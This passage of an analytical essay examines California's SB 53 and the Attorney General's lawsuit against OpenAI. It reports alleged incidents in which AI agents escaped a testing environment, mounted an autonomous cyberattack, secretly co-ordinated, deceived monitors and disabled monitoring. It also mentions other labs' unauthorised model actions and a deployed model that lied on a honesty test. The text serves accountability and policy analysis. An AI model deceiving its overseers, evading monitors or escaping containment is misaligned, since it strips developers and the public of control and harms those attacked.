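The last row depends on facts that are partly in dispute. Escaping a restriction is not necessarily deception, since a model can exploit a weakness without hiding anything. It is closer to deception when agents secretly co-ordinate while their developer believes they are isolated, and the Attorney General alleges that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". SB 53 excludes deception during a test designed to produce it, but the agents were taking a test of hacking ability, so the exclusion probably would not apply.

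OpenAI would also have to accept that the event showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A large autonomous cyberattack is good evidence of that risk, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision. If the event qualified, OpenAI had to report it within 15 days of discovery, so by 5 August at the latest, counting from its own announcement. The public cannot find out whether it filed a report with Cal OES, because such reports are confidential.

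#### The subpoena and the lawsuit

After a series of incidents involving OpenAI's models, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed the company (CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced a coalition of 15 states seeking answers and referred to an experimental model that OpenAI had "released", but California's complaint places the agents inside the company's research environment. The difference matters because SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer releases a model, and a model can evidently do damage before release.

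On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) summarises the state's allegation that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had left the testing environment. The state makes these claims "on information and belief", the usual legal phrase for claims a party believes but has yet to prove.

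The complaint also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of "the full universe of incidents" it knew about. The state says OpenAI responded to the subpoenas with some public information and blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms.

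The figure of 80 is difficult to interpret without those details. "Lost control" is the state's description, and the events might range from attacks like the one on Hugging Face to a model filling in a web form without permission, as Anthropic's did in Philadelphia. The number of tests is also not public, so OpenAI's containment might have failed 8 per cent of the time (80 in 1,000 tests) or almost never (80 in ten million). The public learned the figure only because a prosecutor had the power to demand it and chose to publish it.

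#### The laws behind the lawsuit

The complaint's caption cites California's unfair-competition law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisances, which are conditions that harm or endanger a whole community. Neither the caption nor the introduction mentions SB 53. News reports of the case, including *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), do not mention a claim under SB 53 either.

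SB 53 could still play a part in the case. The unfair-competition law prohibits "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, and plaintiffs often use it to sue over breaches of other statutes. But the state has focused mainly on dangerous conduct and misleading statements.

That choice makes sense because SB 53 doesn't prohibit unsafe testing as such and its fines are modest, whereas Boone reports that Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Older laws on nuisance and fair dealing may therefore restrain OpenAI more than SB 53, which California passed for that purpose.

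#### Safety statements as evidence

The case still relies heavily on OpenAI's public statements. The Attorney General alleges that the company repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, while failing to follow its own internal policies. Under the unfair-competition law, the state generally has to show that such statements were likely to deceive people, but need not prove that OpenAI intended to deceive them. SB 53's ban on misleading statements is narrower, and its good-faith exception would give OpenAI another defence.

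Publication therefore had a legal effect independent of SB 53. A promise sent only to a regulator could hardly have misled OpenAI's customers. Because the company made its assurances publicly, the state can compare them with what happened in July and ask a court to treat the difference as deception.

Candid disclosures can also become evidence. Bonta cited OpenAI's October report that its agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a later research report finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. A cautious lawyer at another company might conclude that it is safer not to publish such findings, which is the fear of lawsuits that opponents of disclosure describe. But the state also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency, and that accusation would have been stronger against a company that had published nothing.

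#### OpenAI's response

Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He wrote that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort to understand and address misaligned model activity" since the attack, and that it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from instructions. The company also said it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General and would continue to do so.

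The complaint about being singled out has some support. Anthropic reported its own models' unauthorised actions in October, and the Irreplaceable Education Fund's lawsuit also names Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies. Citing press reports, the Fund alleges that several developers were investigating first dozens, then hundreds and finally thousands of attacks and similar events. But similar problems at other companies do not explain why OpenAI would withhold its own list. Pusateri's statement to Boone does not directly address the allegation that OpenAI withheld the list, or the figure of 80. A court may decide whether the company's answers to the subpoenas were adequate.

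### Beyond one company

The three cases do not show how often AI developers break their promises. All three concern OpenAI, and the Midas Project made the accusation in two of them. It made its allegations public because it thought it had found a problem, but nobody has published a list of the releases it examined and found acceptable, which would be needed to calculate a rate.

OpenAI may also look worse than its competitors partly because it publishes more. Without the frank note in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, the Midas Project would have had much less evidence. A watchdog would find few contradictions in a thin framework and a short system card, however carelessly the developer tested its models.

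Gallagher describes disputes at other companies, which suggests that the problem is not limited to OpenAI. In February 2026, Google released an updated version of its Gemini 3 Deep Think mode that scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new evaluations after any "material increase in performance". It first said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then added that it had run further ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led Gallagher to suspect that the updated mode had been running on the newer model. Google did not confirm this in the replies Gallagher reports.

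The case of xAI is simpler because the company had committed to a numerical limit. Its framework of August 2025 ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. The company said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Readers can disagree with that exception, but the limit itself was clear, whereas OpenAI's disputes over the meaning of "in conjunction with" and "where appropriate and practicable" remain unresolved.

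These examples come from the same source as the first two OpenAI cases, a watchdog with reason to emphasise failures. They also cannot show whether publication made any company more careful. OpenAI faced a public accusation in February and a similar one in September, under a different framework. Publicity may have had little effect, or OpenAI might have done worse without it.

A better study would include every model that the covered developers released in a year. Before looking at the results, the researchers would list each promise that an outsider could check. Two people would then independently score each promise as kept, broken or impossible to judge. The count would show whether OpenAI is unusual and which kinds of promise companies break most often. It would still miss events like most of the 80 that OpenAI allegedly admitted, unless someone with access to the companies' internal records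 supplied them.
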